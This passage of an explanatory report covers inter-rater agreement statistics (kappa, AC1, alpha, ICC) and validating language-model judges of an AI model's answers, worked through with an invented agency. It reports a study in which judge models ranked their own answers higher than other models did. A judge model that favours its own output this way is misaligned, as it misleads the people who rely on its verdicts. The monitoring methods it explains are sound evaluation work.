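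AC1 also has statistical advantages. In simulations cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026), it varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) tested many coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and favoured AC1 over kappa. However, its benchmark was Holley and Guilford's G, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements. G ignores prevalence by design, so the test assumed much of what is in dispute, which makes the result less persuasive.

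The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high when reviewers show no shared ability to find faults. Menzner and Leidner point out that it can be positive even when reviewers label at random, if both favour the same label. The table adds two such cases to the agency's.

| Invented case | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's reviewers | 92% | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
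| Half the answers rejected | 92% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| One reviewer rejects 32 answers, the other accepts everything | 92% | 0 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Each reviewer rejects a random 8% | 85% | 0 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

AC1 would still be 0.91 if a reviewer approved all 400 answers without reading them. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports a similar case, with kappas of exactly 0 on subsets where one annotator always chose the dominant category. It treats these kappas as an artefact because AC1 and percent agreement stayed high. The annotator may well have been right every time, but an annotator who never uses the other category provides no evidence that they can recognise it, and a kappa of 0 fairly reflects that.

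Menzner and Leidner also cite Vach and Gerke's argument that AC1 answers a different question from kappa, so replacing kappa with it doesn't correct the original answer. This seems right. AC1 stays close to percent agreement when faults are rare, which is reasonable if agreeing that an item is sound matters as much as agreeing that it is faulty. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of defects, most of which they should leave unticked. The agency also benefits when its reviewers agree that an answer is sound, but its decision depends mainly on whether they can find the faults. It should therefore report kappa and the agreement on faults, with AC1 as an optional addition rather than a replacement.

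### Coefficients for other kinds of review

Many reviews use more than two verdicts or more than two reviewers. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the agreement coefficients for different designs, and the table gives a rule of thumb for the common designs.

| Reviewers give | Number of reviewers | Missing verdicts? | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories | Two | No | Cohen's kappa |
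| Ordered grades | Two | No | Weighted kappa |
| Unordered categories | Three or more | No | Fleiss' kappa |
| Categories or grades | Two or more | Yes | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Numerical scores | Two or more | Depends on the version | Intraclass correlation |

**Weighted kappa** gives partial credit when reviewers' grades are close but not identical. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, where larger gaps between grades count as more disagreement. Linear weights are proportional to the gap, and quadratic weights are proportional to its square.

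Suppose two reviewers grade 100 answers as sound, slightly faulty or seriously faulty. They agree on 60 sound, 10 slightly faulty and 8 seriously faulty answers. They disagree between sound and slightly faulty on 16, and between slightly and seriously faulty on 6, with each reviewer stricter on half of each group. Unweighted kappa is 0.54, linear weighted kappa is 0.65 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.76. All three come from the same verdicts, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the report names the weights.

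**Fleiss' kappa** handles three or more reviewers. For each answer, evaluators calculate the share of reviewer pairs who agree. If *n* reviewers score an answer and *nⱼ* of them choose category *j*, that share is

Σ *nⱼ*(*nⱼ* − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

When three reviewers split two to one on an answer, one of the three possible pairs agrees. Evaluators average the share of agreeing pairs over all the answers, then correct for the agreement expected by chance, which they calculate from the overall proportion of verdicts in each category. Every answer needs the same number of verdicts, but different reviewers can judge different answers.

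**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Evaluators choose how to measure disagreement. Any difference between unordered categories usually counts as 1, and the squared difference is common for numerical scores. Alpha can be calculated even when some verdicts are missing, so it is useful when a reviewer leaves halfway through or when different combinations of reviewers judge different answers. Answers with only one verdict don't count towards it.

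Menzner and Leidner show that alpha estimates chance agreement from all the reviewers' verdicts pooled together, as Fleiss' kappa does, while Cohen's kappa uses each reviewer's verdicts separately. James is therefore not quite right to describe alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two reviewers assign unordered categories and no verdicts are missing. Both coefficients are 0.46 for the agency because its reviewers reject equally often. If one had rejected 48 answers and the other only 16 of those 48, Cohen's kappa would be 0.47 and alpha would still be 0.46. The gap widens when one reviewer is much stricter than the other.

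**The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC)** estimates how much of the variation in numerical scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between reviewers or random error. James lists six versions. Some treat the reviewers as a sample from a larger pool, so a reviewer who always gives one point less than the others lowers the coefficient. Others measure only consistency and ignore such a constant gap.

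The version also determines whether the ICC measures the reliability of one reviewer's score or of the average of several. An average is more reliable because differences between reviewers partly cancel out. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, if one reviewer's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The choice of agreement statistic can greatly change the result. *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert) describes a study in which 31 clinicians in Flanders checked a language model's summaries of 30 hospital discharge letters. The median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36, but the ICC was 0.945. The researchers attribute the gap partly to questions about layout, to which nearly everyone answered "yes".

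Averaging probably explains more of the gap between kappa and the ICC. For 31 reviewers with an individual reliability of 0.36, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average score a reliability of 0.946. On the questions about content, where the answers were more balanced, Fleiss' kappa for judging an item correct was 0.24. The formula turns that into 0.907, almost the same as the reported ICC of 0.908. If the ICC of 0.776 for the summaries' overall quality is also for an average of 31 reviewers, a single clinician's score would have a reliability of only about 0.10. An organisation that plans to have one or two people review each answer needs the coefficient for that number of reviewers.

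### Cut-offs are conventions

Many reports translate a coefficient into words with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch admitted that these divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Krippendorff is stricter. He advises researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80.

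On Landis and Koch's scale, the agency's kappa of 0.46 is "moderate", while the same percent agreement on the balanced sample would give a kappa rated "almost perfect". By Krippendorff's standard, the agency's reviewer agreement is well below the level needed to support even tentative conclusions. Neither standard accounts for the consequences of missing a fault.

The labels are even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so Landis and Koch's scale does not carry over, but researchers still use it. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a second annotator checked quality-control decisions, most of them "acceptable", for a set of video tests. The paper reports 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879, which it calls substantial to near-perfect on that scale. Agreement between the two reviewers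 who each reject a random 8% of answers would also count as "almost perfect", with an AC1 of 0.83.

An organisation can set a more useful threshold by starting from the decision it has to make. The agency could check whether the fault rate stays below its limit under each reviewer's verdicts, and when every answer that either reviewer rejected is counted as a fault. This strictest count gives 12%, so the disagreements do not change the result if the limit is 15%. They do if the limit is 10%, and the agency then needs better evidence before it expands the system.

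### Intervals for an agreement coefficient

A coefficient calculated from a sample needs a confidence interval, and bootstrapping can produce one for any agreement coefficient. The evaluators draw 400 answers at random from the original 400, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They keep both reviewers' verdicts on each answer together and recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval.

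For the agency's kappa of 0.46, a standard large-sample formula gives an interval of about 0.30 to 0.62, and resampling should give a similar one. That range runs from "fair" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The interval for agreement on faults is about 0.36 to 0.64. It depends on only the 48 answers, out of 400 in the sample, that at least one reviewer rejected.

If reviewers split answers into claims, the evaluators should still resample whole answers to calculate the confidence interval. Claims from the same answer often share a cause of error, so treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Piccioli and colleagues, for example, resampled whole court judgments, each with all its issues and citations. The two experts' agreement on which legal issues a judgment contained, measured by F1, was 88.1%, with an interval of 79.2% to 97.8%. The wide interval is appropriate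 because the experts had only 20 judgments in common, even though they identified up to 47 issues in them.

Resampling answers does not account for how much agreement depends on which reviewers were chosen. Among Deschepper and colleagues' 31 clinicians, kappa ranged from 0.07 for one pair to 0.56 for another. A hospital's conclusion about how well clinicians agree would have been very different depending on which of these pairs it hired, and scoring more letters would not have corrected this. An agency with only two reviewers can't estimate this variation. It could ask a third and fourth person to score a random share of the answers, which would at least show whether the first pair is unusual.

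### Pooling different criteria

Reviewers often score several things at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether its citation works and whether it is polite. Combining these into one agreement figure can make a difficult judgement look reliable. Deschepper and colleagues asked 61 questions about layout and 33 about content. For a typical layout question, 96.8% of clinicians gave the same answer, compared with 83.9% for content. The combined figure was 93.5%, much closer to the layout figure because there were nearly twice as many layout questions. For questions about the content of the medication section, agreement was only 69.4%.

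Adding irrelevant criteria can inflate percent agreement further. Suppose the agency's rubric has ten kinds of fault, and the reviewers never tick nine of them. On the tenth, their verdicts match the agency's original table. Percent agreement across all ten is 99.2%, although the reviewing has not improved.

Menzner and Leidner show that a pooled coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each criterion, with weights that depend on how chance agreement is estimated. A method like that of Fleiss' kappa gives little weight to criteria on which nearly all verdicts are the same, and no weight to those on which all are the same. The pooled coefficient for the agency's ten criteria therefore stays at 0.46. AC1 gives such criteria the most weight, so it rises from 0.91 to 0.99.

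The agency should calculate agreement separately for each criterion and not pool the criteria. If it needs a single figure for a summary, it should report agreement on the criterion that matters most to the decision, which here is whether the answer is faulty.

### When reviewers agree and are both wrong

High agreement shows that reviewers apply a standard consistently, but not that the standard is right. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can experts with similar backgrounds who share blind spots. Tight deadlines may also produce it if they lead everyone to make the same superficial judgement. Reviewers who edit a shared draft may also leave the same mistakes in it.

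The agency can roughly estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Both caught 16 of the 36 known faults, and the other 20 were each caught by only one reviewer, so each reviewer caught 26 on average. If they found faults independently, the total would be about 26 × 26 / 16 = 42, which suggests both accepted around six faulty answers. The fault rate would then be about 10.5% instead of 9%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

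It is optimistic to assume that the reviewers miss faults independently. If some faults are hard for everyone to spot, or both reviewers learned the same outdated rule, they will have missed more than six. It would be better to have a senior colleague check a random 100 of the 352 answers that both reviewers accepted against the current rulebook. If all 100 were sound, there could still be up to about ten faults among the 352, by the rule of three, but the check would limit the damage from shared mistakes.

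### What a disagreement can mean

In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank argued that much disagreement reflects genuine variation in how people judge, though evaluators often treat it as noise to remove. James likewise cautions against reading low agreement as proof of poor data. When the agency's reviewers differ on an answer, one of them may have made a mistake, the rubric may be vague, or two competent people may interpret the rule differently. Each cause calls for a different response, so the agency should identify the cause before settling the verdict.

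Deschepper and colleagues traced some of their clinicians' disagreements to unclear instructions. The prompt for the medication section asked for "temporary medication", which the clinicians interpreted differently. In one case, a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not among the discharge medicines. The model described it as "unchanged", and some clinicians marked this as a hallucination, meaning information absent from the source. The section's reported hallucination rate of 7.8% therefore depends partly on how clinicians read the instructions.

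Reviewers also disagree about where one category ends and the next begins. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had two people sort 100 free-text replies about personal disputes into five categories of blame. Kappa was 0.57, but rose to 0.76 when the researchers merged the categories into two, based on whether the reply blamed the person telling the story. The disagreements were mostly between neighbouring categories. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so agreement on ordinary ones was probably higher.

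The agency could run the same test on a rubric with several grades of fault. If agreement rises sharply when it merges the grades into "acceptable" and "faulty", the reviewers broadly agree on which answers are faulty, and the grade definitions need work. If agreement stays low, the reviewers disagree on which answers are faulty at all. Merging also changes how common each verdict is, so the agency should check the counts as well as kappa.

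The counts can also show whether one reviewer is consistently stricter than the other. Piccioli and colleagues' two experts identified 47 and 37 legal issues in the same 20 judgments, and the first expert's list included every issue on the second's. They had written the guidelines together and tested them on 20 other judgments, so a lack of preparation probably doesn't explain the difference. One expert had a lower threshold for what counted as a separate issue. Neither of the agency's reviewers was consistently stricter, since each rejected 16 answers that the other accepted.

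For the 32 disputed answers, the agency could proceed as follows.

1. **Repeat the review.** After a week or two, each reviewer scores the disputed answers again, mixed with some undisputed ones and without seeing any earlier verdicts. If a reviewer reverses a verdict, the first one may have been a slip or the case may be very close.
2. **Compare reasons.** Each reviewer writes down the rule that decided the verdict and the part of the rubric they applied. If one of them overlooked a rule, the disagreement was a mistake. If they read the same line of the rubric differently, the rubric is vague.
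3. **Rewrite and test again.** The evaluators clarify the rubric, and the reviewers score a fresh random sample. If disagreement of the same kind largely disappears, the wording was probably to blame.
4. **Ask other experts.** If reviewers still differ after reading the same rule and agreeing on what the rubric means, several specialists give independent verdicts. A lasting split suggests a real difference of expert opinion.

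A majority vote would be a poor way to settle the last kind of disagreement. Suppose the rulebook allows a heating allowance in "exceptional hardship", and experienced caseworkers disagree about whether a broken boiler qualifies. An answer that says "yes" without qualification presents one defensible reading as settled, and a majority vote would hide that problem. The agency should either decide its policy, which would help caseworkers whether or not they use the assistant, or keep both verdicts and report the answer as contested. A high share of contested answers on one topic would be a good reason to leave that topic out of the expansion.

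### What to report

The evaluators should choose their main coefficient before they see the verdicts. Menzner and Leidner recommend this because different coefficients answer different questions, and it is easy to pick the most flattering one afterwards. They also recommend reporting percent agreement, how common each label is and at least one alternative coefficient. For each important criterion, the agency's report should include:

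- the full table of first verdicts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they prefer
- percent agreement, and agreement on each verdict separately
- the chosen coefficient by name, with any weights, its interval and what the evaluators resampled
- how many reviewers took part, how the agency chose them and whether they worked blind
- how many disagreements the reviewers settled, by what method and in which direction
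- how many answers remained contested.

The agency's entry might then read: "Two reviewers independently scored 400 answers and agreed on 92%. They both rejected 16, and each rejected another 16 that the other accepted. Agreement was 0.96 on acceptable answers and 0.50 on faulty ones (95% interval 0.36 to 0.64). Cohen's kappa was 0.46 (0.30 to 0.62). After discussion, the reviewers judged 20 of the 32 disputed answers faulty, which brought the total number of faulty answers to 36." A manager can see from this that the 9% fault rate depended on having two reviewers, because either one alone would have missed an average of ten of the 36 known faults.

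## Using a language model as a reviewer

The agency's two reviewers each reviewed 400 answers, but they could not keep up with 2,000 caseworkers. Reading a year's 100,000 answers once, at five minutes each, would take more than 8,000 hours. A judge model can score that many far more cheaply. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) collected 684,000 automatic evaluations of medical chatbots' answers in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*.

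Their results also show why a judge needs testing first. Three judge models applied the same instructions to the same answers, and the average kappa between them was only 0.118. Two of them agreed on 97.6% of answers about whether the chatbot had suggested lab tests or a specialist, yet their kappa was 0. On whether a patient's writing style changed the chatbot's advice to seek medical care, ratings from two judges led to opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. A team using only one judge would not have seen these disagreements. The judges were small models from 2024, and today's larger ones may well agree more often.

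### Validating a judge against blind labels

The agency already has 400 randomly drawn answers on which to test the judge, with reference labels that its reviewers settled without seeing any automatic verdict. The evaluators give the judge the reviewers' rubric and the relevant parts of the current rulebook. They refine its instructions on answers from the rubric's trial, keeping the 400 for the test. Then they freeze the model version, instructions and settings, and run the judge on all 400. The invented results are as follows.

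| | Truly faulty | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Judge accepts it | 9 | 346 | 355 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

The judge's accuracy is (27 + 346) / 400 = 93%, against 91% for a judge that accepts everything. Kappa separates the two more clearly, at 0.63 for the judge and 0 for accepting everything. The most useful figures for the agency are the judge's recall of 27 / 36 = 75%, its precision of 27 / 45 = 60%, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers it flags, of 18 / 364 = 4.9%. The recall is much less certain than a sample of 400 would normally make it, because it depends on only 36 faulty answers. Its 95% interval runs from 59% to 86%.

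These figures describe one judge with one set of instructions. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), three judge models applied seven safety criteria to chatbots' replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for the three judges. An organisation that tries several judges and keeps the best should test that judge again on fresh labels, because part of its lead may be luck.

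Running the judge twice is also worthwhile. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) had five current language models judge each comparison twice. On everyday user questions, the models repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts.

### Five statistics that are one number

Reports on judge models often list several agreement statistics, as if each confirmed the others. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, audited 24 papers on automatic evaluators and found that the choice of statistic depended on the scale and on how the papers treated ties and invalid outputs, which they rarely explained. The paper also sets out a classical result that makes much of this reporting redundant. When there are only two verdicts, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and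 the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP, FP, FN and TN are the four counts of the confusion matrix. The rank correlations add no information because ranking zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers. For the agency's judge, all five statistics are 0.63, so reporting them all would provide only one piece of evidence. They can differ, and may all be informative, when a judge scores on a continuous scale.

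Kappa adds some information to phi. The two have the same numerator, apart from a factor of two, but kappa falls further below phi as the judge's flagging rate moves away from the true fault rate. The agency's judge flagged 45 answers when 36 were faulty, so the two figures are nearly equal. If it had flagged all 36 faulty answers and 36 sound ones, phi would be 0.67 and kappa 0.62.

Accuracy and kappa don't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, because swapping the judge's verdicts with the reference labels leaves both unchanged. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend also reporting the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall.

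### When the judge cannot assess an answer

Many judges can return a third verdict, "cannot assess", when they lack the information to decide. This is separate from the assistant's own refusals to answer. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example with 100 items, in which a person and a judge each decide whether a criterion is met, unmet or impossible to assess. Three common ways of handling "cannot assess" verdicts give three different results.

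| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the item | 70 | 71% | 0.416 |
| Count it as "unmet" | 100 | 70% | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third verdict | 100 | 60% | 0.370 |

All of these are acceptable, but each measures something different. Leaving items out measures how well the judge does when both sides give a verdict. If the omitted items are the hard ones, that figure will overstate the judge's overall performance. Suppose the agency's judge had returned "cannot assess" on six of the nine faults it missed. Leaving those out would raise its recall from 75% to 90%, although it would have found no more faults.

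The agency should keep the third verdict, send those answers to a reviewer and report how many there were. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a change in the share of these answers is often the first sign of unstable instructions or a different mix of cases.

### Correcting the fault rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge now scores 2,000 further answers from the pilot and flags 12% of them. That is not the fault rate, because some flags are false alarms and some faults have no flag. If θ is the true fault rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share it flags should be

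*p* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

Rearranging gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to judge models:

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

For the agency, this is (0.12 − 0.049) / (0.75 − 0.049), or about 10%.

The uncorrected figure is too high here, but with these error rates it would be too low if more than 16.5% of answers were faulty. At 16.5%, the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. If the fault rate rose to 30% after expansion, the judge would flag only 26% of answers, so a chart of uncorrected figures would understate how much worse the assistant had become.

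The correction gives a negative fault rate if the judge flags fewer answers than its false-alarm rate implies, and the usual remedy is to report zero. The denominator *r* − *f*, known as Youden's J, also measures the judge's quality, and a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. The agency's J is 0.70. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises checking J before trusting any corrected estimate, and cites earlier findings in epidemiology that the correction can leave an estimate less accurate than the raw figure.

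### Carrying the judge's uncertainty into the interval

An uncorrected 95% interval for 12% of 2,000 answers runs from 10.6% to 13.5%, which excludes the corrected estimate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this problem 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of accuracy. The uncorrected interval almost never contained the true value at nearly all of those levels.

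They recommend an interval that also allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Its core is this variance:

Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*m*₁] / (*r* − *f*)²

Here *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty answers in the validation sample. With Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments, the agency's interval is 6.2% to 14.5%.

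About three-quarters of the variance comes from the second and third terms, which depend on the 400 human labels, so scoring more answers cannot reduce those terms. Using this judge has made the estimate of the pilot's fault rate less precise. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the interval would run from 6.6% to 13.9%, compared with the 6.6% to 12.2% that the agency got from the human labels alone.

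Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a language-model judge helps. If 9% of answers are faulty, the condition implies that a judge equally accurate on faulty and sound answers must be right about 93% of the time. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. None met the condition, although the strongest came close. On an easier benchmark, even a small model met it.

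Another method, PPI++, starts from the human estimate and adds part of the difference between the judge's flagging rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Fiedler found it more stable than Rogan and Gladen's correction. The judge flagged 11.25% of the 400 labelled answers and 12% of the 2,000 others. The weight that minimises the variance is 0.48, so the agency's estimate is 9% + 0.48 × 0.75% = 9.4%, with a large-sample interval of about 7.1% to 11.6%. This is a modest improvement on using the human labels alone.

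Expansion can undermine either method. Suppose 20% of answers to the new caseworkers are faulty. If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate had not changed, it would flag 19% of the answers, and Rogan and Gladen's correction would correctly give 20%. PPI++ with the pilot's labels would give only about 13%, because it assumes that the labelled answers resemble the new ones. But if the new questions were harder to judge and recall fell to 50%, Rogan and Gladen's correction would also give 13%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often scientific reviewers made similar points, lists the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation. The agency can check that assumption for its new users only by labelling some of the answers they receive.

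The judge may be more useful for finding faulty answers than for counting them. If its error rates hold, the 240 answers it flagged include about 150 of the roughly 200 faulty ones. Reviewers could find those 150 by reading 240 answers instead of 2,000, and learn which rules the assistant gets wrong. They would still need to sample the unflagged answers, which would contain the other 50 or so faulty answers.

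### Biases in current judges

Early judge models often preferred whichever answer came first, or the longer one. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether this is still true. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they simply repeated the comparison. Swapping the order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the five models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. All five newer models marked down the better answer when the researchers padded it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the older models, rewarded padding.

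An emotional tone still changed many verdicts, and so did adding a citation to the better answer. The citation result matters for an assistant that cites its sources, but the citations in the test were invented and some were implausible, so distrusting them may have been reasonable. The tests also compared pairs of answers, whereas the agency's judge scores one answer at a time. The agency could run a similar check by lengthening some sound answers without changing their content and seeing whether the judge starts to flag them.

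Model judges also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers. To separate favouritism from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. Models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher on average than the other models did, and all eight showed the bias. It persisted with and without a scoring rubric. It also persisted when the models' names were hidden, and was slightly weaker when they were shown.

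The comparison is with other models, not doctors, so it can't establish which ranking was closer to good medicine. It is still a strong reason not to judge an assistant with the model it runs on. Reese and colleagues followed this rule by choosing judges that had written none of the replies.

### Errors that judges share

A judge from another company can still make the same mistakes as the assistant. If both learned an old savings limit in training, the judge may accept the outdated answer as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when models marked one another's answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The overstatement was often greater for models from the judge's own provider or family.

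Validation on the agency's 400 answers captures this effect for the present assistant, because the nine missed faults include shared mistakes. The result does not carry over to another assistant. In one of Fiedler's case studies, a judge had a J of 0.38 on biology answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. If the agency replaces the model behind its assistant, it should measure the judge's errors again before comparing the new model with the old one.

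Using a panel of judges helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all fail together. Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. In Reese and colleagues' test, a majority vote of three judges had a kappa of 0.74, no better than the best judge alone.

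Some of these shared errors may be problems with the labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) suggests that judges may read a rubric literally while human raters follow unwritten conventions. When a confident judge disagrees with the reference label, a reviewer should check both the judgment and the label.

### When the judge or its work changes

Providers update their models, and even a minor update can make a validated judge useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) scored the same research proposals with two successive versions of Mistral Small, an openly available model. After the update, 59% of the top-ranked group changed, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Adjusting the average would not fix this, because the scores no longer distinguish good proposals from bad ones.

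The agency can detect such a change by keeping a fixed set of labelled answers and running every new version of the judge on them. *Who Drifted* (2026) calls these answers anchors. If a new version flags 60 of the original 400 answers instead of 45, the change must come from the judge, because the answers are the same. Some verdicts will differ even when the agency reruns the same version, so it should measure that variation before deciding how large a change is a concern.

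Anchors cannot detect a change in the questions. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people when users, policies or the mix of cases change, and expansion may change all three. Detecting this drop in agreement requires new human labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that relabels about 300 outputs a week. The sample covers each of the judge's possible outcomes and includes extra outputs from newly added items. The company also checks the new items separately because problems tend to appear there first. The agency could do the same with its newest offices and weight the results as it did for appeals.

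### Does human-level agreement justify replacing reviewers?

Human reviewers disagree too, so a judge model can arguably take a reviewer's place if it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test that needs only a modest number of labelled examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends it to reviews in which different people score different items. The extended test repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the panel stays about as high. About 100 items were often enough, and in simulations with known answers the test made more correct decisions than existing methods.

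This is better than relying on a kappa label, but it tests whether the judge behaves like another reviewer, and reviewers can all make the same mistake. The standard also drops when reviewers agree poorly, although poor agreement is a reason to fix the rubric first. At the agency's fault rate, 100 answers would include only about nine faulty ones. A judge that misapplies one rule can also repeat the error across all 100,000 answers, while a reviewer who misunderstands the rule affects only the answers that person reads.

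A judge and reviewers also need to be compared against the same labels. The agency's judge has a kappa of 0.63 and its reviewers have 0.46, but these figures are not comparable because the first measures agreement with the settled labels and the second measures agreement between the reviewers' first verdicts. Against the settled labels, the average reviewer caught 26 of the 36 faults and wrongly rejected 6 sound answers, which gives a kappa of about 0.74. The judge caught one more fault but wrongly rejected three times as many sound answers. On this comparison it does not look better than the reviewers, although the reviewers have some advantage because they helped to settle the labels.

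Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) also compared language models' judgments with physicians' in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*. They took 40 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice, and had a language model write its own reply. Three physicians decided whether each reply was consistent with the specialist's. The best judge model had a kappa of 0.75 against the physicians' majority vote, which they describe as comparable to the agreement between physicians (0.69 to 0.90).

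That range measures each physician's agreement with a majority that includes their own vote. Between pairs of physicians, kappa was only 0.34 to 0.59. The judge's agreement with individual physicians was 0.55 to 0.65, so it agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the best of several judges using the same cases they scored it on.

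With only 40 cases, the interval for the judge's kappa is wide, from 0.47 to 0.90. The majority vote split the cases evenly, so a kappa of 0.75 means that the judge agreed with the majority on 35 of them. The runner-up's kappa of 0.70 means that it agreed on 34. The judge's F1 of 0.89, with "consistent" as the positive category, implies that all five of its errors were inconsistent replies that it passed. It therefore missed 5 of the 20 inconsistent replies, or 25%, with an interval of 11% to 47%. A hospital could reasonably use these results to justify a larger trial, but not to estimate precisely how often the judge misses inconsistent replies.

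## Checking whether answers are grounded in their sources

A grounding check compares each claim in an answer with the source material the assistant had at the time. When a reviewer or a judge model marks an answer as faulty, the check helps to show what the verdict alone doesn't: whether the assistant added something of its own or accurately repeated a rule that no longer applies. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists groundedness, factual accuracy and factual completeness as separate criteria for the British government's chatbot, since an answer can meet one and fail another.

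### Turning an answer into labelled claims

During the pilot, the agency should log the exact passages that the assistant retrieved for every answer and the version of the rulebook they came from. Three months later, a reviewer may find different text in the rulebook, and repeating the search may return different passages.

The log should also keep the caseworker's question, because some claims in an answer may come from it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that accepts a claim if it follows from the source document or the user's request. If a caseworker mentions that a client has savings of 4,000, the assistant can repeat the figure without a passage to support it.

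Reviewers then split the answer into claims and look for each one in the stored passages. Suppose the only passage reads, "A close relative can claim a funeral grant within six months of the funeral. The grant covers burial or cremation fees." The assistant answers, "A close relative can claim a funeral grant within three months of the funeral. The grant covers burial fees, and payment takes about two weeks. I hope this helps."

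| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A close relative can claim a funeral grant. | Supported | The passage has the same rule. |
| The time limit is three months after the funeral. | Contradicted | The limit in the passage is six months. |
| The grant covers burial fees. | Supported | The passage includes burial fees. |
| Payment takes about two weeks. | Not found | The passage has nothing on payment times. |

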